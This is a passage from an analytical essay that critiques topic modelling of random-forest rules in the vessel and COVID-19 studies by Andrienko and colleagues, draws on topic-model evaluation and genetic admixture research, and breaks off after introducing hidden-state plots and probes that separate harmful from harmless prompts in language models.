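Because a condition covers an unbroken range, each feature has only ten possible codes, and the nine vessel features give at most 90 terms. A condition such as "speed above 1 km/h" gets the code 1111 if its threshold lies in the lowest interval, because it still overlaps all four intervals. If the thresholds are spread evenly, this happens to about a quarter of all conditions with a single bound. The code then records that the rule uses speed, but not any limit on it. The paper does not mention whether such terms stayed in the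 table. If they did, some topics could consist largely of terms that record no limit on any feature.

Andrienko and colleagues factorised the table with NMF, which earlier studies had found effective for short texts. They give two figures for the number of vessel rules in it. They report 8,903 rules when describing the editing, but refer to "the 9,903 rules remaining after editing" when describing the topic model. The second figure looks like a misprint, because only 9,515 rules were left before the editing began, and subtracting the deletions they list gives 8,903.

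### Choosing 13 topics and 10 topics

The researchers ran NMF with every number of topics from 5 to 25. They stopped at 25 because larger numbers produced degenerate topics with one dominant term and almost nothing else. To compare the models, they looked at each rule's dominant (largest) topic weight, which is low when no topic fits the rule well. They preferred models in which even the worst-fitting rules had fairly high dominant weights.

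The table shows which number of topics gave the highest weights at different percentiles. The 5th percentile, for instance, is the weight that 5% of the rules fall below.

| Forest | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 15th percentile | Number chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | 16 and 22 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| COVID-19 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

For COVID-19, ten topics also did better from the 15th percentile to the 95th, so the researchers prioritized different parts of the ranking in the two studies. They also preferred 13 vessel topics because more would be harder to interpret. These are sensible reasons for choosing a display, but they do not show that the vessel forest has 13 recurring patterns.

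The comparison also depends on the scale of the weights, which NMF does not fix. In the earlier example, the football and economic topics had equal weights in document 4. Doubling the football topic's term weights would halve its document weights, so the economic topic would become dominant in that document. Halving the term weights instead would make football dominant.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, describe this freedom as unavoidable but inconsequential in most applications. It does matter when an analyst compares absolute weights across models. The usual solution is to normalise the topics. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with Random Effects* (2026), for example, makes the term weights of each topic add up to 1.

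Scaling each topic's term weights to sum to 1 can favour one number of topics over another. Suppose a topic consists of five equally important terms, each with a weight of 0.2. A rule that contains all five needs a topic weight of 5 to reproduce its entries of 1. If the topic has only one term, with a weight of 1, a topic weight of 1 is enough. Broad topics therefore get higher weights than narrow ones, which may make a model with fewer topics look better. If each topic were instead scaled so that its largest term weight was 1, both topics would have a weight of 1.

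Andrienko and colleagues do not state how they normalised the weights. In the vessel study, the dominant weights ranged from 0.0017 to 0.2802. They cannot be shares that add up to 1 for each rule, because the largest of 25 such shares is always at least 0.04. Before treating 13 as the best number, an analyst would need to repeat the comparison with a fixed scale and see whether the peak stays there.

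### What the vessel topics seemed to show

After fitting the model, the researchers compared the topic weights of rules that predict different classes:

| Predicted class | Topics with substantial weights | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Forward movement | 1–4, 8 and 9 | high speed, low curvature |
| Trawling | 1 and 4; 5 and 7; 8, 9 and 11 | straight movement; lower speeds; large deviations from a steady course |
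| Entering or leaving port | 0, 3 and 6; also 2, 4, 8 and 9 | short distances from port; also longer ones |
| Anchoring | 10 | low speed, high curvature, short distance from port |

Anchoring has the clearest link to a single topic, even though few rules predict it and the class therefore contributes few documents. An earlier model in the 2025 slides by Andrienko and colleagues had only six topics, and one of them was also closely associated with anchoring, so the link did not depend on choosing 13 topics. However, a simple chart of the value ranges in the rules had already shown that anchoring rules require very low speeds and short distances from port, so the topic model was not needed to discover the link.

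The researchers found topics 08 and 12 less intuitive. Both topics combine low curvature, which suggests a straight track, with a high value of a feature they interpret as zigzagging. The way the two features are defined may explain this combination. Both features describe how a vessel's distance from its starting point changes over time. Curvature is the sum of the changes in distance, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest distance. The zigzag feature is the logarithm of how far the distances deviate from a straight trend line.

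Suppose a vessel sails straight out from its starting point at 5 km/h for an hour and then at 15 km/h for another hour. Its hourly distances from that point are 0, 5 and 20 km, so its curvature is 20/20 = 1, the lowest possible value. Because it sped up, however, its distances deviate from the best-fitting line by between −3.3 and +1.7 km, a spread of 5 km. A second vessel circles near its starting point, at distances of 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0 km. Its curvature is 2/0.5 = 4, but its deviations spread over only 0.5 km. The vessel on the straight course therefore has the higher "zigzag" value. Topics 08 and 12 may simply describe vessels that change speed on a straight course, which would not indicate an error in the forest or the topic model.

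The interpretation of the port topics is more doubtful. Many rules for entering or leaving port had substantial weights on topics with longer distances from port. The researchers took this as support for their view that the forest's definition of this class does not fully match domain logic. Yet during editing they had deleted every rule for this class that required a minimum port distance above about 0.92 km. The remaining rules may set lower minimum distances that the code still records as "higher", or they may limit the maximum distance. They may also share only the speed and curvature conditions of those topics, since a rule can have a high weight on a topic without containing all its terms. The researchers would have to read the rules to find out which explanation is right.

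### What the COVID-19 topics seemed to show

Most of the ten COVID-19 topics link incidence in different weeks. Topic 6 describes five weeks of stable incidence at the highest level and topic 7 at the lowest, while topics 3 and 8 describe a rise followed by a slight decline. Only topics 0 and 5 link mobility in different weeks, and topic 0 is dominant in very few rules. Rules with topic 5, a drop in mobility to its lowest level, most often predict incidence level 2, but some predict the other three levels. Andrienko and colleagues concluded that the forest mainly captures how incidence changes over time and links it only weakly to mobility.

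In another set of slides on this forest, however, Andrienko and colleagues report that 232 rules have no mobility conditions and 46 have no incidence conditions. If these are among the 7,173 original rules, at least 96% of the rules contain both kinds of condition. The topics may not show this connection because most rules restrict mobility in only one or two of the six weeks. High mobility three weeks ago and high mobility four weeks ago are different terms, so a link between incidence and mobility may be divided among many terms, each too rare to have much weight in a topic.

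This count shows only that weak links between topics are poor evidence of a weak link in the forest. Like the earlier count of mobility conditions, it does not prove that mobility matters.

### One pattern, several topics

The same problem arises with the codes for a single feature. Suppose the third speed interval starts at 5 km/h, and two trees trained on slightly different samples set limits of 5.1 km/h and 4.9 km/h. The first condition gets the code 0011 and the second 0111. Any speed that satisfies the first condition also satisfies the second, but NMF treats the codes as two unrelated words.

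Suppose 100 rules combine low curvature with SpeedMinimum__0011 and another 100 combine it with SpeedMinimum__0111. With two topics, NMF reproduces this table exactly by making one topic for each code. An analyst might conclude that the forest has two strategies, although all 200 rules describe fast vessels on straight courses.

Something like this may have happened in the vessel model, where five of the 13 topics (00, 01, 02, 08 and 12) combine higher speeds with low curvature. These topics differ in other conditions, such as port distance, so some of the divisions may be real. RuleSense shows each code as a row of light and dark cells, which helps a careful reader notice when two topics' ranges overlap.

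Another encoding could use each digit as a separate term, so that 0011 and 0111 would share two terms. But a single condition would then produce up to four terms that often occur together, and some topics might describe only one feature.

Correlated features, such as the median and the lower quartile of speed, can divide a pattern in the same way. After a tree has split on one, a split on the other at a similar value separates few additional cases, so the two conditions may seldom occur in the same rule. NMF may then put them in different topics, even if they select nearly the same vessels. An analyst with the data could check this by comparing the vessels that satisfy each topic's rules.

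### Conditions near the root

Some conditions occur together because of where they are in the trees. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) explains that each branch of a tree contributes a condition to the rules of all the nodes below it. If the first two levels of splits divide a vessel tree's 100 or so leaves evenly, each root condition occurs in about 50 rules, and each pairing of a root condition with one from the next level occurs in about 25. Two conditions from the last splits may occur together in only one or two rules.

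Conditions near the root are often important, because the algorithm chooses the split that best separates the classes at that point. But frequent co-occurrence does not show that two conditions interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, studied when co-occurrence in a forest does indicate an interaction. They weight each path by the probability of following it from the root when turning left or right at random at each split.

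Their simplest example has two independent conditions, A and B, each true half the time. The outcome is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise, so A and B interact. Compare this with an outcome to which each condition adds 1, whether or not the other is true. In that case there is no interaction. The same calculation for both outcomes gives:

| | Both conditions needed | Each condition adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
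| Rules per tree | 3 | 4 |
| Chance that a random path contains both A and B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a random path contains A | 3/8 | 1/2 |

A and B appear together equally often in both cases, but A appears on fewer paths overall when both conditions are needed than when A matters by itself. This is because trees that test B first don't need to test A when B is false.

Behr and colleagues proved that a group of $s$ conditions appears together on a random path with probability at most $2^{-s}$, and that, with enough data, only interactions or combinations of interactions reach this limit. The smallest groups that reach it are the interactions themselves. In the table, the pair reaches its limit of 1/4 in both cases, but A alone reaches its limit of 1/2 only if there is no interaction. A topic model does not compare a group's probability with its limit.

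The proof assumes that the features are independent and that no feature belongs to more than one interaction. The vessel features are not independent, because four of them summarise the same speeds. Behr and colleagues also found that if too few features are available at each split, the conditions that appear together may be unrelated to the outcome.

NMF also counts every leaf as one document, however unlikely a random path is to reach it. That probability is 1/4 for a leaf two splits below the root and 1/1,024 for a leaf ten splits below, but each leaf contributes one rule. Parts of the tree with many small branches can therefore dominate the topics.

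### Coverage and predictions

Small branches often apply to few inputs, and the topic model also doesn't account for how many inputs each rule applies to. Suppose 100 rules with one combination of conditions each apply to three vessel segments, and 10 rules with another combination each apply to 300. The second group applies ten times as often in total, but the first gives NMF ten times as many documents. NMF minimises the total error over all the rules, so fitting the first group well reduces that total more. Repeating each rule in proportion to its coverage would show how much this matters, although measuring coverage requires data.

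The predicted classes do not influence the topics, so the link between topic 10 and anchoring is not built in, which makes it more convincing. The lack of such links for the other classes is weaker evidence than it may seem, because sibling rules share all but their last condition and will often have similar topic weights even when they predict different classes. Some topics will therefore include several classes, for the same reason that a rule map shows some mixing.

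In their 2025 slides, Andrienko and colleagues plotted the rules by their six topic weights and found that the classes did not separate. They concluded that random forests "lack interpretable, consistent class definitions". The plot does not justify such a broad conclusion, because sibling rules on either side of a sharp class boundary could also lie close together on it.

### Different topics from the same table

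NMF can also give different topics for the same table, even after the analyst has fixed their scale. Consider four rules that contain every combination of two speed conditions and two port conditions:

| Term | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| fast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| near port | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| far from port | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With four topics, one exact solution gives each term its own topic, so every rule is the sum of two topics. This suggests that speed and port distance are separate factors. Another exact solution gives each rule its own topic, such as "slow and near port", which suggests that the forest uses four particular combinations. The table gives no basis for choosing between them.

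Two topics cannot reproduce this table exactly, but again at least two solutions are equally good. One has a "slow" topic and a "fast" topic, each with half weights for both port conditions. The other has a "near port" topic and a "far from port" topic, each with half weights for both speeds. Both have a total squared error of 2, the smallest possible with two topics. The solution the software finds may depend on its initial guess.

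In the notation used earlier, where $X \approx WH$, many such alternatives follow from the identity

$$WH = (WQ)(Q^{-1}H)$$

which holds for any invertible matrix $Q$. The new tables are a valid solution if neither contains negative numbers. If $Q$ only reorders or rescales the topics, their meaning stays the same. Other choices of $Q$ mix them. Normalising the topics does not rule this out, as *NMF-FFB* (2025) notes.

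For two topics, *Stochastic Matrix Factorization* (2016) shows that a given product $WH$ has only one factorisation if each topic has a term that the other lacks and a document that does not contain the other topic. Such conditions do not help if two different products fit the table equally well, as in the two-topic solutions above. For larger models, *Nonnegative matrix factorization with side information for time series recovery and prediction* (2017) points out that uniqueness is computationally difficult to check.

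Fu and colleagues show what mixed topics can look like by comparing two sets of five topics from 1,683 news articles. LDA spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics, while a method designed to give unique topics kept the scandal separate from a strike, a space mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. The methods differ in other ways too, so uniqueness may not explain the whole improvement. Readers can recognise the mixing because they know these were separate events, but they have no list of true themes for a forest's rules.

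NMF may still produce stable topics for many real tables. An analyst can test this by running it from different starting points and matching the topics between runs. Andrienko and colleagues do not report such a test for their final models, but it is encouraging that the anchoring topic reappeared with a different number of topics.

### How the experts used the topics

The experts who assessed RuleSense quickly understood why topics might be useful but had trouble interpreting them. E1 and E3 needed long explanations. E1 came to like the table of features and topics as an alternative to word clouds, but the experts still found it hard to connect abstract topics with vessel behaviour. The charts of topic weights were hard to read without step-by-step guidance.

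E3 called the topics an "insightful test" of whether recurring combinations of conditions make sense to people. But E3 also thought it unrealistic to expect a model to form conditions as a person would, so a strange topic doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad. This limits the test, because a forest may pass or fail it for reasons unrelated to its predictions.

E4 made the strongest case for the method, arguing that topics reveal fragments of strategy that recur across a large set of rules and so give a broader overview than filtered subsets do. This describes well what a stable topic can show, provided that "strategy" means a recurring combination of conditions. It does not establish whether the forest's vote depends on that combination.

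The researchers and E5, the epidemiologist, interpreted the COVID-19 topics in nearly opposite ways. The researchers thought the topics confirmed that the forest captures changes in incidence over time. E5 saw stable high or low levels in them, which reinforced the impression that the forest does not capture trends. Both could point to topics that supported their view. A sequence of weekly limits can describe a rise even if the forest never calculates the difference between two weeks, so the disagreement may partly be about what counts as capturing a trend. E5 found it difficult to get new epidemiological insights from such fragmented topics and needed the researchers' help to interpret them.

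### Pattern mining as an alternative

Frequent-pattern mining finds exact combinations of items that occur together more often than a chosen threshold. Andrienko and colleagues consider topic modelling better at finding indirect relationships. If each pair of items among A, B and C often occurs together, but all three rarely do, pattern mining may miss the group while a topic model puts them in one topic.

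A topic can also mislead by grouping conditions that never all appear in the same rule. Suppose that, of 300 rules, 100 contain only conditions A and B, 100 only A and C, and 100 only B and C. A model with one topic gives all three conditions equal weight, so an analyst who reads the topic as "A and B and C" would be describing a rule that the forest does not have.

The researchers themselves prefer pattern mining for finding combinations that distinguish between outcomes. They used it on rules from a model that predicts the potency of chemical compounds, and found combinations of substructures that were frequent in rules for high potency but rare or absent in rules for low potency. A topic model does not search for such differences, because it does not use the outcomes.

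Deng describes a method that treats each condition in a rule as an item and the predicted class as another item, then searches for combinations of conditions that usually occur with a particular class. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 rules contain both low speed and a short port distance, and that 150 of those 200 predict anchoring. The combination has a support of 200/1,000 = 0.20 and a confidence of 150/200 = 0.75. If only a fifth of all the rules predict anchoring, the combination is strongly associated with that class.

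These figures are easier to check than a topic weight, because anyone can list the 200 rules and count them again. They also do not depend on an initial guess or on the scale of a factorisation. However, a confidence of 0.75 means that three quarters of the rules predict anchoring, which may differ greatly from the share of vessels that the forest classifies as anchored.

Pattern mining shares other weaknesses with the topic model. Conditions near the root still occur together often, and correlated features can still split a pattern. Numerical thresholds also need grouping into intervals, although Deng suggests using the feature's name as the item instead, which avoids the boundaries but loses the values. Because both methods look for conditions that occur together within a rule, neither would find the walking forest's interaction between wind and temperature.

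## Topic models tested on human readers and simulated ancestry

Andrienko and colleagues appear to have been the first to fit topics to a classifier's rules, so no earlier work shows how far such topics can be trusted. Topic models of text and genomes have a longer history. Researchers have tested the text models on human readers and the genome models on simulated populations with known ancestry.

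### Finding the word that does not belong

Most topic models of text present a topic as a list of its most probable words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. They shuffled the six words and asked readers which one did not belong. Readers can easily spot "apple" among five animal names. If the five topic words have nothing in common, readers can only guess, and will be right about one time in six.

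A second test examined the link between topics and documents. Readers saw an article's title and opening sentences, along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three were the topics the model gave the most weight in that article, and readers had to identify the fourth, which had a low weight.

Chang and colleagues applied both tests to LDA, to Hofmann's earlier model and to the correlated topic model, a variant of LDA in which some topics tend to occur together. They fitted each model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. Eight paid online workers completed each set of puzzles.

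One topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight readers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic. Readers had no trouble with other topics, such as one about painting and museums.

The researchers also measured statistical fit by how well each model predicted the words of articles not used to train it. The correlated topic model generally predicted best, but readers did worst on its puzzles in both tests. Across models and numbers of topics, readers tended to be less successful at finding intruders when the model predicted better. Chang and colleagues suggest that some of the correlated model's puzzles may have been harder because the intruder could come from a closely related topic. That might explain part of its poor result, but the finding is still a reason not to choose the number of rule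 topics by fit and assume that the best-fitting topics will make the most sense.

### Scores that replace readers

Human tests are slow and expensive, so developers of topic models usually rely on automatic coherence scores. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which for two words $w_i$ and $w_j$ is

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

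Here $P(w_i)$ is the share of short passages in a reference collection that contain the word, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. If two words each occur in 20% of passages and occur together in 10%, the score is log(0.10/0.04)/−log(0.10) ≈ 0.40. The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

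Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that presented new neural topic models and claimed more coherent topics. None included a systematic human evaluation. The team then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 readers per topic because they calculated that eight were too few to detect differences reliably. One neural model, D-VAE, had by far the highest NPMI, an automated measure of coherence. Readers spotted the intruder words inserted into its topics more often, but gave LDA's topics better ratings.

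Some individual topics show how far the score can depart from human judgment:

| Words in the topic | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Readers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, … | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, … | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, … | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, … | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

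The abbreviations in the first row often appear together in company earnings reports, which raises their NPMI, but they mean little to most readers. The second row shows a weakness in the human test. Its words come from property listings, which are a distinct kind of text in the newspaper, but most readers could not find the intruder because they did not know what connected the other words.

Hoyle and colleagues also compared random sets of 50 topics as if each set came from a different model. Even with the most reliable automatic score, about a fifth of the significant differences between sets did not appear in the readers' judgments.

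The mismatch between coherence scores and readers' judgements can be greater in a specialised field. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and recruited ten philosophy students as judges. Top2Vec had the highest coherence on a score related to NPMI, but the students found only 69% of its intruders, the lowest share for any model. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, but the students found 90% of its intruders, the highest share. NMF came between the two on both measures.

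Prouteau and colleagues introduced another test, in which judges see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best, so its topics were easy to tell apart, even though each was relatively hard to recognise as a single theme. The margins of error were wide, and the intruder results depended slightly on how close in meaning the intruders happened to be to the topic words.

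### Language models as readers

Some researchers now give these puzzles to a language model. *S2WTM* (2025), for example, presents a new topic model and uses GPT-4 to rate its topics from 1 to 3 and to find intruders. This makes the tests cheap, but the results still depend only on each topic's top words.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test closer to how analysts use topics. A judge reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic and writes a label for it. The judge then sees seven more documents, scores how well each fits the label and ranks them. If the topic is useful, the documents the judge considers most typical should also have the highest topic weights.

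The test used Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress. On the Wikipedia articles, people's judgments agreed better with LDA's weights than with those of two newer models. NPMI had almost no correlation (−0.18 to 0.01) with how well a topic did with human judges. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a single human judge. However, their rankings of topics by quality agreed only moderately with people's, and less on the bills than on the Wikipedia articles. The language models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

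Hoyle and colleagues point out that people often disagree about a bad topic, and that a single language model used in place of a person does not reproduce this useful signal.

### Agreement between runs

A topic that makes sense to readers may still disappear when the analyst runs the algorithm again. Recent studies differ on how serious this is. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) reports consistently high agreement between NMF runs from different random starts, even with more than 25 topics. *TriTopic* (2026) reports less favourable results for topic models based on clustering, such as BERTopic, with two runs often having an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 (1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance). The paper promotes a rival method, so there was an incentive to stress the problem.

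Differences between runs do not always matter. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) notes that two models can have different topics but relate the documents to one another in the same way. An analyst of rules should therefore compare which rules the topics group together, as well as the conditions listed for each topic. In the study's LDA experiments, the random starting point affected the results more with 5 topics than with 200, so using fewer topics does not necessarily make the results more stable.

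High agreement between runs does not prove that the topics are right either. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated 50 collections of documents from ten known topics and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. The fitted topics were generally more similar to one another than to the topics that produced the documents. The main exception was a set of topics that shared no terms, for which LDA reliably found the most important terms.

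The vessel topics are more like the harder cases, since several of them combine higher speeds with low curvature. One simulation is particularly relevant because its terms had an order. Each topic was a bell curve over neighbouring terms, much as a pattern in a forest's rules may be spread over neighbouring value ranges. Repeated runs with the wider of two bell curves agreed less than those in any other simulation when the researchers compared complete topics. Agreement between runs also gave the weakest indication in that simulation that there were ten topics.

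### Genomes as documents

Geneticists use almost the same model to study ancestry. *On Estimation and Selection for Topic Models* (2011) notes that they developed it independently of the researchers who work on text. Their best-known program is STRUCTURE, which Pritchard and colleagues introduced in 2000. Its parts correspond to those of LDA:

| LDA | STRUCTURE |
|---|---|
| document | one individual's genome |
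| term | a genetic variant at a particular place in the genome |
| topic | an ancestral population, with its own frequency for each variant |
| topic proportions | shares of the genome that come from each ancestral population |

*Posterior predictive checks to quantify lack-of-fit in admixture models* (Mimno, Blei and Engelhardt, 2014) describes how the admixture model generates a genome. The model first draws the individual's ancestry proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. At each place in the genome, it then draws an ancestral population for each of the individual's two copies, and a variant for each copy according to that population's frequencies. The main difference from LDA is that each place has its own short list of possible variants, whereas LDA draws every word from the whole vocabulary.

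The user chooses the number of ancestral populations, $K$, and usually displays the result as a bar plot. Each bar represents one individual, and its coloured segments show the estimated ancestry proportions.

STRUCTURE works well when a population's history resembles the model it assumes. *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots* (Lawson, van Dorp and Falush, 2018) gives the example of African Americans. Most of their ancestors 500 years ago lived in West Africa or Europe, in populations that had been largely separate for tens of thousands of years before they mixed. STRUCTURE finds two ancestral populations and estimates an average European share of 18%, a reasonable measure of that mixing.

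### Three histories behind one bar plot

Lawson and colleagues simulated three histories for a population called P2. They included 13 populations in each simulation and analysed the results at $K = 11$ with ADMIXTURE, a faster program based on a similar model.

| Scenario | Origin of P2 |
|---|---|
| Recent admixture | P2 is a mixture of 50% P1, 35% P3 and 15% P4 |
| Ghost admixture | half of P2 comes from P1 and half from an unsampled "ghost" population, whose closest relative is P3 |
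| Recent bottleneck | P1 and P2 are sister populations, and P1 recently shrank to a small number of people |

The bar plots were almost identical. In each one, P2 appeared to be a mixture of P1, P3 and P4, although this was true only in the first scenario.

In the ghost scenario, the program had no sample from the missing population, so it modelled that population's contribution as a mixture of its closest relatives. The program assigned a larger share to P3 than to P4 because P3 was more closely related to the ghost population, although neither had contributed to P2.

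In the bottleneck scenario, chance changes in a small population had made P1 genetically distinctive. The program gave P1 its own ancestral population and assigned part of P2 to it, because the two sister populations were still genetically similar. It filled the rest of P2's bar with the next-closest populations. The colours therefore showed degrees of relatedness, which a reader could easily mistake for proportions of mixing. Agreement between runs does not rule out this mistake, because the misleading pattern comes from the model's assumptions and not from the random start.

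Researchers made a similar mistake with real data from the Ari of Ethiopia, who include groups of Blacksmiths and Cultivators. In the bar plots, the Blacksmiths appeared to descend from a single ancient population and the Cultivators looked mixed, so two research teams tentatively concluded that the groups had different origins. A third team, led by van Dorp, used simulations and other methods to show that the groups had split from a common population. The Blacksmiths had then gone through a bottleneck, probably because other people marginalised them. Once the team allowed for the bottleneck, the two groups had nearly the same ancestry.

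### Checking what the model leaves unexplained

Lawson and colleagues built a check called badMIXTURE, which compares the bar plot with information the model did not use. For each stretch of a person's genome, another program finds the most closely related individual in the sample. Adding up these matches gives the person's "palette", the share of their genome that is closest to each labelled group. The palettes differed between the three scenarios even though the bar plots did not.

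If P2 really is a recent mixture, its members' palettes should be the same mixture of the ancestral populations' palettes. Let $A$ be the table of ancestry proportions from the bar plot, with one row per individual, and let $C$ be the table of observed palettes. badMIXTURE looks for ancestral palettes $X$ that make $AX$ as close as possible to $C$. The least-squares solution is

$$X = (A^T A)^{-1} A^T C$$

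and the residuals are the differences $C - AX$. An invented example with one typical member from each of three groups shows how this works. The bar plot describes East and West as unmixed and Middle as half East and half West. Each cell gives the shares of the palette closest to East, West and Middle, in that order.

| Group | Observed palette (%) | Predicted palette (%) | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
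| East | 70, 20, 10 | 65, 15, 20 | +5, +5, −10 |
| West | 20, 70, 10 | 15, 65, 20 | +5, +5, −10 |
| Middle | 30, 30, 40 | 40, 40, 20 | −10, −10, +20 |

Members of the Middle group are more closely related to one another than the mixture can explain. No choice of ancestral palettes would remove this pattern, so the members must share some history of their own.

The simulations gave the same kind of signal. The residuals showed no systematic pattern under recent admixture, but in the other two scenarios the model greatly underestimated how much of P2's palette came from P2 itself. Under recent admixture, two members of P2 have the same ancestral source at a given place in the genome with probability 0.50² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.395, while a member of P2 and a member of P1 share a source with probability 0.50. Members of a recently mixed population should therefore have little special relatedness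 to one another.

The ghost and bottleneck scenarios left similar patterns in the residuals, so the residuals alone did not clearly separate them. The estimated ancestral palettes helped, because the ghost scenario produced a more uniform palette. Patterned residuals therefore show that the simple explanation is wrong, but identifying the right one takes further work.

Other geneticists use a related program, evalAdmix, which tests whether the residuals of different individuals are correlated. In *Kinship clustering within an ecologically diverse killer whale metapopulation*, the best-supported number of ancestral populations was one. The researchers also tried two, and the bar plot showed a gradual west-to-east change that would have been easy to interpret. Correlated residuals showed that this pattern did not fully fit the data.

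Mimno and colleagues also suggest checking a fitted model by simulating new data from it and seeing whether they resemble the real data. They fitted the same model to four genetic data sets and generated 100 artificial versions of each. The similarity between individuals in the real data was close to that in the simulations for three of the data sets, but did not match it for the fourth, which covered 1,387 Europeans.

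Such checks are also more informative than searching for the one correct $K$. Lawson and colleagues argue that real populations have no true value of $K$, and that looking at many values makes it easier to find support for what one already believes. Some values may not give a repeatable answer. *African bushpigs exhibit porous species boundaries* required the three best runs to fit almost equally well, and 4,000 runs with nine ancestral populations did not meet this criterion.

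### What carries over to rules

An analyst could give intruder puzzles to people who know about ships, but would need to redesign them so that the intruder concerns a feature the topic does not use. Suppose a topic combines high speed with low curvature and a long distance from port. Readers could spot "very low speed" as the intruder because it contradicts "high speed", even if the topic made no sense to them.

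Failure on this test would also be hard to interpret. Some vessel topics combine low curvature with high "zigzag" values. A straight course can have both, but many readers would pick out the zigzag condition, just as Chang's readers picked out "taxis". The test measures whether a topic matches readers' expectations, which may differ from how the forest decides. The ProxAnn procedure seems more suitable because it would ask an expert to label a topic and then judge whether particular rules fit the label.

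Rules are also very short. A typical vessel rule has about six conditions, while the simulated documents of Magsarjav and colleagues had 100 to 300 terms. If half of a document's terms came from one topic, and we could see the source of every term, the standard error of the estimated share would be about 0.035 for a document with 200 terms, but 0.20 for a rule with six conditions. Topic weights are therefore much less certain for a single rule than for a news article.

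A rule is more like a genome than an article in that each feature can have at most one code, just as each place in a genome has its own list of variants. LDA does not enforce this limit, so it could generate a rule that requires both very low and very high speed. An analyst could follow Mimno's method by generating artificial rules from a fitted LDA model and counting these impossible combinations. However, a vessel rule has only nine features to compare, while a genome has hundreds of thousands of places. Lawson and colleagues warn that with few genetic markers, their check may leave no interpretable signal.

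Their equation does not transfer directly to the inputs that rules cover. A mixed genome is made of pieces from different sources, so its palette is an average of theirs, whereas a rule covers only the inputs that meet all its conditions. If 1,000 track segments are slow, 800 are near a port and 300 are both, a rule with both conditions covers only those 300, which may differ greatly from an average of the two larger groups. The evalAdmix approach is easier to adapt. An analyst could subtract the fitted table $WH$ from the original table of rules and conditions, then test whether the residuals of related rules are correlated.

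Rules from the same tree are related in this sense, but STRUCTURE assumes that the individuals in a sample are not close relatives. This relatedness would also distort coherence scores. If a root condition occurs in half of a tree's rules and a condition just below it in a quarter, the pair has an NPMI within that tree of log(0.25/0.125)/−log(0.25) = 0.5, whatever the labels were. In a whole forest the score would usually be lower, because other trees use the same conditions in different places.

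The 8,903 vessel rules in the topic model are not independent documents, because they come from only 100 trees, which themselves learned from overlapping samples of the same data. To test whether a topic recurs across the forest, an analyst should divide the rules by tree, fit the topics separately to each half of the trees and compare the results. Dividing the rules at random would put rules from the same tree in both halves and make the topics look more stable than they are.

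## Plots of language-model hidden states that separate harmful from harmless prompts

In a popular kind of plot, a language model's hidden states for harmful prompts lie apart from those for harmless ones. A model that refuses some requests and answers others acts as a classifier of prompts, and researchers often take such plots as evidence that the model represents whether a prompt is harmful. But the harmful and harmless prompts often come from different data sets, and prompts from one data set resemble one another because of their common origin, as rules from one decision tree do. The gap may therefore reflect the data sets' styles instead of harm.

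### From a prompt to a dot

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. A stack of layers, also called blocks, then updates these lists. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update in layer $l$ for the token at position $t$ as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

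The list $h_t^l$ is the token's hidden state at that layer. The attention term adds information from the tokens up to position $t$, and a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron produces the last term. Only the final token's state can include information from the whole prompt, so most researchers plot that state.

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so each prompt is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. PCA or t-SNE places these points on a plane, and the colours show each prompt's label in the data set. Neither the positions nor the colours show whether the model refuses the prompt.

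Many studies also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether a prompt is harmful. A common measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing.

### What researchers conclude from the plots

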